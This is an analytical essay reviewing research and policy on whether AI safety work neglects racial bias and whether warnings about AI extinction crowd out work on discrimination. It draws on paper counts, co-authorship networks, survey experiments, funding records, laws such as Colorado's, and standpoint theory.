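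Silva and Oduro also examined how these 254 abstracts describe the harm. They found that 245 used ethics terms such as "bias" and "fairness". Only three described racial harm in safety terms, alone or alongside ethics terms. One was *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), in which Becerra Sandoval and Jing draw lessons from community campaigns for road safety. Several of the other 251 papers studied safety techniques but still presented the problem as one of fairness. These papers found that programs for removing toxic language, and the training meant to align chatbots, work badly for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English.

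The two fields also rely on different evidence. A paper can use several kinds, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

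Silva and Oduro argue that harm to Black people has been revealed by the kinds of evidence missing from the safety column. This is true of the study of the hospital algorithm, which needed real patients' records. The pattern is weaker in their own sample. Of the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21 percent draw on participants, 19 percent on systems in use and 14 percent on audits, so at least 46 percent use none of these.

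Part of the contrast has an innocent explanation, since nobody can audit a superintelligence that does not exist. But this explanation is limited, because safety research has moved towards the language models behind chatbots, and someone could study the millions of people who use them.

### The charge of circularity

Silva and Oduro classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A team's two years of work on racism in chatbots would therefore normally count as ethics, and safety researchers would look indifferent to race even if they studied it.

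They chose this narrow definition because it matches the AI companies' own rules about which risks require action. The same companies use "safety" more broadly elsewhere. *Brainrot* (2026), a survey of what the industry treats as safety, found that "discrimination and hate speech" has been a primary consideration throughout the development of generative AI. However, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that companies increasingly treat bias as a fault in a model's personality to fix before release, and less as something to measure once people use the product.

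Silva and Oduro concede that the finding "race research is classified as ethics" is "partly true by construction", and say they do not base their argument on it. They rely on three measures that they say do not depend on the class label: how often safety papers mention race, which words describe the racial harm, and where the research appears.

The count of safety papers that mention race depends on how papers are labeled, because the rules move the papers most likely to discuss race out of the safety class. Still, the remaining safety papers almost never mention race, even in passing. They include 91 papers that test models for harmfulness and trustworthiness, a topic defined to include biased and unfair outputs, and none of the 91 makes race a substantial part of its subject.

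Vocabulary is a better measure, but it isn't independent. The prompt included each paper's class, which may have influenced how DeepSeek interpreted the words. "Bias" is also the usual name for what these researchers study, so using it doesn't imply that the harm is minor.

Place of publication is the clearest of the three measures because counting it doesn't require deciding whether a paper is about safety or ethics. The three ethics conferences published 2.5 percent of all the papers and 55 percent of the race-focused ones. The four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30 of the 254 race-focused papers. People who study racial harm evidently publish at different conferences from most safety researchers, whether because reviewers elsewhere reject their papers or because they publish where their colleagues do.

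A third count, with a different sample, had a similar result. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They included preprints and work from 35 laboratories, which Silva and Oduro had left out. One of the two researchers assigned topics by hand. They describe methods for understanding and reducing bias as "lacking" in the safety papers, and methods that involve the affected people as almost completely absent. The same objection applies, though less strongly, because they too had to decide which papers were about safety before they counted.

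### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 hand-picked terms, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They kept the papers that contained at least one term, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 609 of these papers, or 9.5 percent, contained both safety and ethics terms.

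Their main measure is *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, calculated here as the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same field. Suppose a network has ten links, of which five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two cross between the fields. Eight of the ten links stay inside a field, so homophily is 80 percent. For safety researchers alone, five of their seven links are internal (71 percent). For ethics researchers, three of five are (60 percent). Both figures are lower than the overall one because each field's total includes both crossing links.

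Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1 percent. It was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could produce this by keeping every link in place, randomly reassigning the labels "safety" and "ethics", and recalculating the figure. They did this 1,000 times. When two groups are similar in size, random labels leave only about half the links inside a group, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles matched the real figure. They got the same result in another test that kept each person's number of links but changed the partners.

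Besides chance, the labelling method could inflate the figure. Roytburg and Miller label people by their papers, and co-authors share papers. If two people have written two papers each, one of them jointly, half of each person's record is the same paper, so they will tend to get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so the real network would have a higher figure than the shuffled ones even if nobody preferred to work with people in their own field.

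It is also unclear whom the 83.1 percent describes. Roytburg and Miller write that these collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But someone with only safety papers cannot have co-written one with someone who has only ethics papers, so no collaboration among such people could cross between the fields. The calculation must therefore assign some people whose papers mix the two to one side or the other, and the paper doesn't explain how. People with such a mix number 2,328, or 51 percent of the network, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities.

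Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that share an author and found homophily of 71.2 percent, well above half. This figure gets less attention, but I would put more weight on it because each paper's label comes from its own text, which avoids the overlap problem. However, people who write a second paper often stay with the subject of their first.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people hold the two fields together is also weaker than it appears. In the version published in July 2026, as in the preprint, 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics run through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. With shuffled labels, the figure is 86.4 percent. Almost all of the concentration would appear even if the labels meant nothing, because a few prolific people connect everybody else in most research networks.

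The distance between the fields in the co-authorship network is more informative, but it is modest. The share of safety-ethics researcher pairs within five co-authorship links of each other is 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent when field labels are assigned at random. The share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 percent.

### Specialisation or exclusion

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between what counts as catastrophe and what counts as bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. Another possible explanation is that researchers specialise, and those who never publish on a particular harm may still think it matters. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) divides the subject in roughly this way, with ethics covering the effects of present systems and safety those of transformative future ones. It attributes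 the apparent conflict between the two fields mostly to misunderstandings.

The counts can help to choose between these explanations. If safety researchers were leaving out Black people in particular, their abstracts should mention harm to other people reasonably often. But only 11.3 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to any people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts, and among interpretability papers the share is 2 percent. The lack of attention to race is therefore mostly part of a general lack of attention to harm to people.

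Specialisation explains most, but not quite all, of the count. Of the 246 safety papers that mention harm to people, at most two (under 1 percent) focus on race, compared with about 8 percent of the corresponding ethics papers. But the rule that classifies work on social bias as ethics could easily account for that gap, so specialisation and the choice of definition together explain nearly everything in the count.

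Silva and Oduro's reply is that a division of labour can exclude people without anyone intending it. Wynter's argument was about whose well-being stands in for everyone's, and a field could get that wrong through habit alone. I think the point is fair, but it means the same numbers would appear whether or not Wynter was right, so they can't confirm her theory.

Specialisation also has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence" and warn that problems on the border between the fields are overlooked. With the toxicity filters, for example, one group builds the filter to make a chatbot safer, and another discovers that it works worse for speakers of African American English. None of the three counts measures whether the second group's results reached the first. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the texts of the two fields are becoming more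 alike, mostly because safety papers increasingly resemble ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may simply be making all abstracts sound the same.

Another part of the omission claim is that people leave out discrimination because they are insulated from it. Neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller recorded the race, gender or income of the people who wrote the papers, or asked whether those people fear superintelligence. Testing the claim would require comparing researchers within one specialty, such as red-teaming. If those who face discrimination mentioned race no more often than their affluent white male colleagues, insulation would be a poor explanation for the omission.

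A count of abstracts also cannot measure what researchers consider dangerous. Saeri and colleagues' panel took discrimination seriously when asked, but an abstract on interpretability would be unlikely to mention that opinion.

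## Experiments and public records on whether extinction warnings crowd out work on bias

The displacement claim can be true regardless of who gives the warnings or whether the warnings are right. Ryan Calo, Crawford's co-author in 2016, restated it in 2023 in the science magazine Undark. He wrote that people could in theory attend to both kinds of harm, but that "money and attention are finite" and the one-sentence statement of that May had itself described extinction risk as a "priority". He added that companies might welcome a change of subject because repairing biased products is expensive. By contrast, he expected work against extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

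### The argument as premises

Critics mostly make the claim in interviews and opinion pieces, where it takes up a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it from such sources as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment in AI, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, (c) leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems.
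2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harms that AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Critics have the most trouble showing causation. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but executives were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Their prominence therefore probably comes from their wealth rather than from what they say about extinction.

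Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument largely unsupported, though they acknowledge some trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about bias may want to spend heavily on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to keep a more capable system under control.

One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter of March 2023. That doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong, but some of its evidence is thin. It supports its claim that companies don't steer discussion towards future risks with a few news stories, such as Google's chief executive calling the biased output of the company's image generator unacceptable. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI to show that politicians still deal with present harms, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month the paper came out.

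Refuting the four effects would not refute the displacement claim either, because a foundation's programme officer could move a grant from fairness to control research without any hype, executive or bill playing a part. The claim is easier to test separately for each thing the warnings are supposed to displace, since public concern, money and law leave different kinds of evidence.

### Public concern after five headlines

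Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, ran the main test of how extinction warnings affect public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

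Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that no group read more lurid writing than another. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing existential harms, present harms and benefits, how likely each is within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

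The table gives the difference that the existential headlines made, compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
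| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted the P values upwards because three or four of 69 tests would pass by chance at the usual threshold of 5 percent.

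The first two rows show that people took in what they read. If the warnings had also distracted them from present harms, the remaining rows should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the significance threshold after the adjustment. The third experiment repeated the question and found a small rise. Given its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, and a fall of 0.2 would hardly matter on a ten-point scale.

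The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the experiments themselves differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi say in the body of their article that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which fits the numbers better than their title does.

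*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that extinction warnings seem to increase concern about present harms rather than crowd it out. The first experiment supports this, but in the third the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The LessWrong post objects that rating a danger as less likely is not the same as being less concerned about it. The impact ratings support this objection, since they were about equal for the two kinds of harm. This is odd, because the end of humanity would surely be worse than misinformation.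 Either the top of the scale was too low to show the difference, or many participants were not picturing extinction.

For the dispute over bias, the biggest limitation is that the category "present harms" combines bias with misinformation, job losses and other problems. Concern about discrimination could have fallen a little without changing the average if concern about jobs rose.

### From readers to editors

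Reading five headlines is only a brief exposure to extinction warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University that heard a talk on the subject and then a two-sided conversation. The median listener's estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, developed without restraint, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards, and people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. The listeners had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, so they were not typical. But a shift of 20 percentage points suggests that longer exposure changes views more than headlines do, and it could also have larger side effects on other concerns.

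Outside such audiences, extinction warnings seem to compete weakly for attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, 2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about extinction mobilised them least and messages about threats to jobs and children mobilised them most. Campaigns against biased software might therefore lose more attention to warnings about jobs and children than to warnings about extinction.

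A more basic limit is that Hoes and Gilardi chose what participants read. In the press, editors choose, and displacement would mean that they commission fewer stories about bias. An experiment that assigns the headlines cannot detect this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see machines as human, likewise counts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of which experts get heard. There seems to have been no independent replication, and no comparable experiment on editors, grant officers or legislators.

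News coverage gives the critics only partial support. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press coverage with a large collection of research on AI risk. The press gave more weight than researchers did to concrete social harms, including economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation, so extinction does not dominate the news. But this comparison can't show whether journalists would have written more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

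*Big bang, low bar* notes that talk of extinction came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. A UK House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks the committee named instead were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, so politicians who stop focusing on extinction may not turn to discrimination.

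### Grants, budgets and staff

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on money and attention from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety side. Grunewald looked at what happened to fairness organisations after warnings about extinction became front-page news that spring.

Funding grew for the best-known groups working on AI bias. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its grants to Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

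Grunewald also used Google searches to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and those for "algorithmic bias" by 0.2, though the second estimate is compatible with no effect. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Both declines are statistically distinguishable from zero, though the second is tiny. The method assumes that nothing else drove searches on both subjects at once, which Grunewald conceded is false.

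This evidence is now dated, and it was weak at the time. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 funding before the warnings. The public dispute could also have benefited famous critics without helping small local groups.

Later figures point the same way but are just as hard to compare. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical projects. That October, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network pledged $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI programme. Both sums are large for their fields. But the $40 million was for a single call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy makes other grants too. The $500 million also covers education, work, democracy and the arts, so only part of it will go to research on bias. There seem to be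 no yearly totals for the two fields that use the same definitions.

Even good totals would not show what each donor would otherwise have funded. Much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from people close to effective altruism, who would usually otherwise give to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare. When such a donor starts funding AI safety, the money is more likely to come from a charity that distributes bed nets than from the Algorithmic Justice League. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which fund much of the work on AI's present harms, have never centred their programmes on extinction. Because the two kinds of work have separate funders, AI safety is less likely to take money from work on present harms.

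Governments come closer to funding both kinds of work from a single budget. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models, which became its AI Safety Institute. That year it also offered £400,000 in a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI. Comparing only these two sums is slightly unfair, because the state's research funder also put £31 million into a programme on responsible AI. When ministers announced the taskforce in April, they talked largely about building up British capability in such models. Extinction became its main subject over the following months, which drew attention away from that industrial policy rather than from work on fairness.

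Calo's argument also suggests that research grants are the wrong place to look. If work on extinction costs companies almost nothing, it can't use up the budget for fixing their products. He argues that it lets them avoid spending that budget at all. He mentions that investors had rewarded technology companies for laying off staff who worked on ethics, privacy and security, but the timing doesn't fit his theory. Twitter dissolved its ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft cut one of its own early in 2023, before either open letter appeared. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superintelligence. Companies seem willing to cut either kind of work when it interferes with their plans.

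### The end of Colorado's discrimination law

In May 2024, a year after the statement on extinction, Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. It would have required companies using AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care or insurance to assess the risks and take reasonable care that the systems did not discriminate.

AI companies and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, objected almost at once that it went too far (Mondaq, *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*). The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and Polis convened a working group to rewrite it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that a duty to prevent discrimination would force it to make its chatbot, Grok, express the state's view of fairness.

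The Justice Department joined the suit against Colorado two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, the same kind of harm that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes the department's broader reason, that winning "the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation.

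On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement of the Colorado AI Act. The lawsuit only partly explains the next few weeks, which Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) describes as a collapse under legal pressure. The replacement bill came from the working group, whose members had agreed on it unanimously, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Even Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original law, now called that law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

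The new law starts in January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them, but it drops the old law's duty of care and compulsory risk assessments. It does not cover software that only summarises information for a human reviewer, which may exempt some chatbots that recruiters use to condense CVs. Lawyers disagree about how much protection remains. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the legislature did not gut the old law, because companies cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination onto one another and will want internal checks to defend themselves in court.

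In this story, businesses, a governor and the federal government publicly cited cost, free speech, equal protection and competition, but not extinction. Their stated reasons don't show that concern about catastrophic risk replaced concern about bias, although a critic could draw that conclusion from the growth of laws on catastrophic risk.

Musk has warned about superintelligence for a decade and signed the March 2023 letter, and his company then went to court against the country's leading law on algorithmic bias. This fits the critics' account of who worries least about biased systems. But it is not an example of extinction warnings crowding out work on bias, because he attacked the law directly, using arguments that did not depend on his views about superintelligence.

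### Brussels, Sacramento, Washington and London

The European Union's AI Act requires checks for bias in "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides on welfare benefits. It also requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, including the bias checks, which had been due that August. The National Law Review reported in July, when the change took effect, that these duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the delay did not suspend them.

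Discrimination rules were postponed, while rules that cover loss of control stayed in force. This looks like displacement, but the people who pressed for the delay did not want either set of rules. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were also easier to postpone because they had not yet begun and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

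California's record fits the critics' argument less well. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, while signing several on deepfakes. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder version of the catastrophic-risk bill, which requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Two days later, state regulations against discrimination by automated hiring systems came into force. He then vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Trade unions backed that bill and business groups opposed it. Both causes had wins and losses in the state within about a year, usually against the same opponents.

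Federal policy has moved much more clearly against work on bias. Biden's 2023 executive order addressed both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, cites it as a case of the two coalitions helping each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. The LessWrong post quotes him saying that he was wrong about both public opinion and policy. Both causes therefore lost when Trump revoked the order.

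Since then, the Trump administration has moved away from work on bias while continuing work on weapons risks, as critics predicted. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases. His AI plan that July called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk, while keeping tests of advanced models for dangers to national security.

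The April order, however, applied to housing and lending as much as to software, and the administration also cut diversity programmes in universities and the armed forces, where superintelligence was not an issue. General opposition to anti-discrimination policy explains all of these decisions, while worry about extinction would explain only those about AI, and not very well, since the officials responsible mostly dismissed that worry at the time.

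The LessWrong post argues that campaigns about bias have instead hurt warnings about extinction, because officials came to associate the word "safety" with those campaigns and then refused to listen to the warnings. Its only evidence is its author's impression of Washington. One reader pointed out that the Zurich experiment does not support this claim, since finding that extinction warnings don't reduce concern about bias doesn't show whether campaigns about bias reduce concern about extinction.

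In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or to help make chemical and biological weapons. This is the critics' best example, because a public body with a single budget explicitly dropped one subject to concentrate on the other.

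The government made the change itself, three days after the American vice-president had attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and many people suspected it wanted to please Washington. The institute would not have existed without the worry that the most capable models could cause extinction, and fairness researchers lost a small share of its work. They may still fairly complain that a large and well-connected public laboratory has now been told not to work on their subject.

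### Companies' own rules

Most of the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are the reported exceptions. Silva and Oduro suggest how this could displace work on bias without anyone intending it. Companies write the frameworks internally, without public consultation. The frameworks determine which tests engineers build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. Silva and Oduro also argue that the safety movement has used political and financial influence to shift governments' attention, citing recent announcements by the governors of California and New York.

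The mechanism is plausible, but the lack of bias rules in these frameworks counts as displacement only if such rules existed before or would otherwise have been written. Companies wrote the frameworks from the start to deal with weapons and loss of control. Before then, no company had a rule requiring it to halt a release if a model treated racial groups differently. Other policies and teams handled bias, and largely still do. In research, the share of conference papers devoted to ethics rose slightly between 2020 and 2025 while safety papers multiplied. These counts don't show whether the ethics share would have risen faster otherwise.

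A threshold for discrimination would also have to work differently. Existing thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen, which engineers can test before release. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer, the job and the applicants. That is a practical reason to deal with bias elsewhere, though Nvidia's review by an ethics committee shows that a company can at least put bias on the same list.

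### What would show displacement

Between 2024 and 2026, rules on catastrophic risk advanced in several places while rules on discrimination were scaled back. The first trend may have caused the second. But models also became more dangerous during this period, and politics turned against anti-discrimination policy, which could explain both trends without one having caused the other.

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs cases in which the warnings were absent but everything else was similar. Suppose that ten state legislatures debated a bill on catastrophic AI risk and ten comparable ones did not, and that new laws against algorithmic bias fell from 10 a year to 6 in the first group and from 9 to 6 in the second. The second group's decline suggests that 3 of the 4 laws lost in the first would probably have disappeared anyway, leaving 1 that the debate might explain. Economists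 call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It works only if the number of new laws would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. That condition is hard to meet here because the states that take up catastrophic risk, such as California and New York, tend to be the ones that regulate technology most.

Records of individual decisions could be more convincing than statistics. If extinction warnings crowded out work on bias, the records would show decisions such as a committee cancelling a hearing on hiring software to make room for one on superintelligence, a bill's sponsor giving up a clause on bias to save one on loss of control, or a foundation telling a fairness group that its money had gone to control research. The British announcement of 2025 comes close to this kind of evidence, but Colorado's records point to other causes.

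The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also gives researchers a better chance than the spring of 2023 did to test whether news about loss of control crowds out coverage of bias. In 2023, warnings of extinction arrived together with GPT-4 and a surge of interest in everything about AI, so Grunewald could not properly isolate their effect. The attack made loss of control big news for a reason unrelated to discrimination. Researchers could count newspaper stories about biased software before and after it, and compare technology reporters, who suddenly had agents to write about, with court and employment reporters at the same papers, who did not. If the technology reporters dropped the subject and the others kept covering it, that would be evidence of displacement in the press, which no experiment with ready-made headlines can provide.

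## Whether the background of those who worry bears on the truth of the worry

Suppose the surveys, audits and paper counts had shown that everyone who fears superintelligence is a rich white man who has never been harmed by an algorithm and doesn't count discrimination as a danger. A critic could conclude that superintelligence isn't dangerous, or only that these men rank the dangers badly, which might be true even if superintelligence is dangerous. These two conclusions need quite different evidence.

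### Rejecting a belief because of its source

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a belief solely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. A dream is poor evidence about a molecule, but chemists have since tested the structure, and their results don't depend on how Kekulé thought of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *The Genetic Fallacy* to separate the original cause of a belief from the reasons people now have to hold it.

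The origin of a claim matters when people can't check the claim themselves. Few spectators could work out why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, but they could trust the move if they knew how the program searched for good ones. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a handbook chapter, likewise allows that a claim's history may be informative, although it need not settle whether the claim is true. Like the chess spectators, most people can't inspect AI systems themselves, so it is reasonable for them to ask who is warning them and why.

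Defenders of the worry have accused its critics of the fallacy of judging a claim by its origins, especially over Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument tracing the worry back to eugenics. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, compares that argument to calling a man a eugenicist because his great-great-grandfather was one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, holds that the real disagreement is about facts, since anybody who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. That seems right about the worry itself but is less convincing about ranking it above climate change, which also depends on how much weight a person gives to the unborn or to people who are already badly off.

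### Standpoint theory

The critics' best answer is that a person's social position affects what they can notice. Feminist scholars, including Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway, developed this idea, called standpoint theory, from the 1970s onwards. It has roots in Hegel, who thought a slave could come to understand slavery better than the master does, and in Marx and his followers, who made a similar claim about workers under capitalism.

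The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three main claims: that what people know depends on their place in society, that marginalised groups are better placed to notice certain things and ask certain questions, and that research, particularly on power, should therefore begin with their lives. The entry borrows an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot, in which one person approaching a building sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. The first person doesn't have to think about the stairs. Similarly, a man who has never been turned down by an algorithm has had little reason to wonder how it works.

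People with less power also have to understand those with more. The Māori had to learn English to survive colonisation, but the colonists could get by without learning Māori. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins applied this idea to Black women in universities, who know the institution from the inside but still see it as outsiders. Gebru, as a Black woman at Google, fitted this description well.

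Hartsock held that a group reaches a standpoint, unlike a point of view, only through a struggle that takes both science and politics. Harding wrote that nobody can have one "simply by claiming it". Being poor or Black therefore doesn't make a person right about AI, and a rich white man can help a group to reach a standpoint. Surveys of race, gender and income do not measure standpoints, so the composition claim doesn't support the critics' argument without further evidence about what the worried have failed to see.

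Haraway objected to the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular, which she called "the God trick". Jecker and colleagues object similarly to imagining oneself into every human life, past and future. Harding kept objectivity as a goal. She argued that researchers who all come from the dominant group leave their shared assumptions unexamined, and that starting from the lives of people outside that group exposes those assumptions. She called the result "strong objectivity".

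One objection to standpoint theory concerns whose standpoint it describes. Critics said early versions presented the experience of white, middle-class academics as that of all women, and Collins and bell hooks responded by developing Black feminist versions. The same difficulty arises with AI. A Kenyan worker who filters training data, a Dutch mother wrongly accused of fraud and a Black professor in California may disagree about which danger is worst, and the theory offers no simple way to choose among their views.

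Helen Longino and Susan Hekman described a problem for standpoint theory known as the bias paradox. If all knowledge comes from some social position, nobody can judge neutrally that marginalized people's view is better. The theory then seems to lead to relativism, in which each group has its own truth. Rebecca Kukla replied that some facts are easier to perceive from some positions, as a missing ramp is for a wheelchair user, even if nobody has a neutral view. Her reply works best where other people can check the claim afterwards, as they can by looking at the building's entrance.

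The objection that matters most for superintelligence is that how people come to propose a claim is separate from how they justify it. According to *Standpoint Then and Now*, Harding originally described feminist empiricists as holding that social position affects only which claims people put forward. An archaeological case fits their view. Researchers who paid attention to gender looked again at netting, basketry and skeletal remains, which broadened the evidence and led archaeologists to re-examine established hypotheses. The researchers looked at this evidence because of their standpoint, but any archaeologist could then study it. Harding could fairly answer that nobody would have looked otherwise.

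### A wrong ranking and a false worry

Standpoint theory is strongest on questions about power, such as how hiring software treats people who need the job. But no group has the experience to develop a standpoint on whether a machine much cleverer than any human would resist being switched off, because nobody has lived alongside such a machine.

Background does matter to one part of the argument for the danger, which concerns companies rather than machines. People will be less able to correct a dangerous system if its maker ignores warnings. An engineer whose employer has dismissed her complaints about bias knows something about how companies treat warnings that the chief executive may not. But her knowledge would make the danger of superintelligence look greater.

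The theory supports much more strongly the charge that those who worry rank dangers badly. Suppose a man scores each danger by its severity and likelihood, and gives extinction 100 points and discrimination 20. He has seldom seen discrimination, and a better-informed person would give it 150. He has ranked the two dangers in the wrong order, though his score for extinction may be right. The remedy is to raise his score for discrimination, since lowering a correct score for extinction would add a second error.

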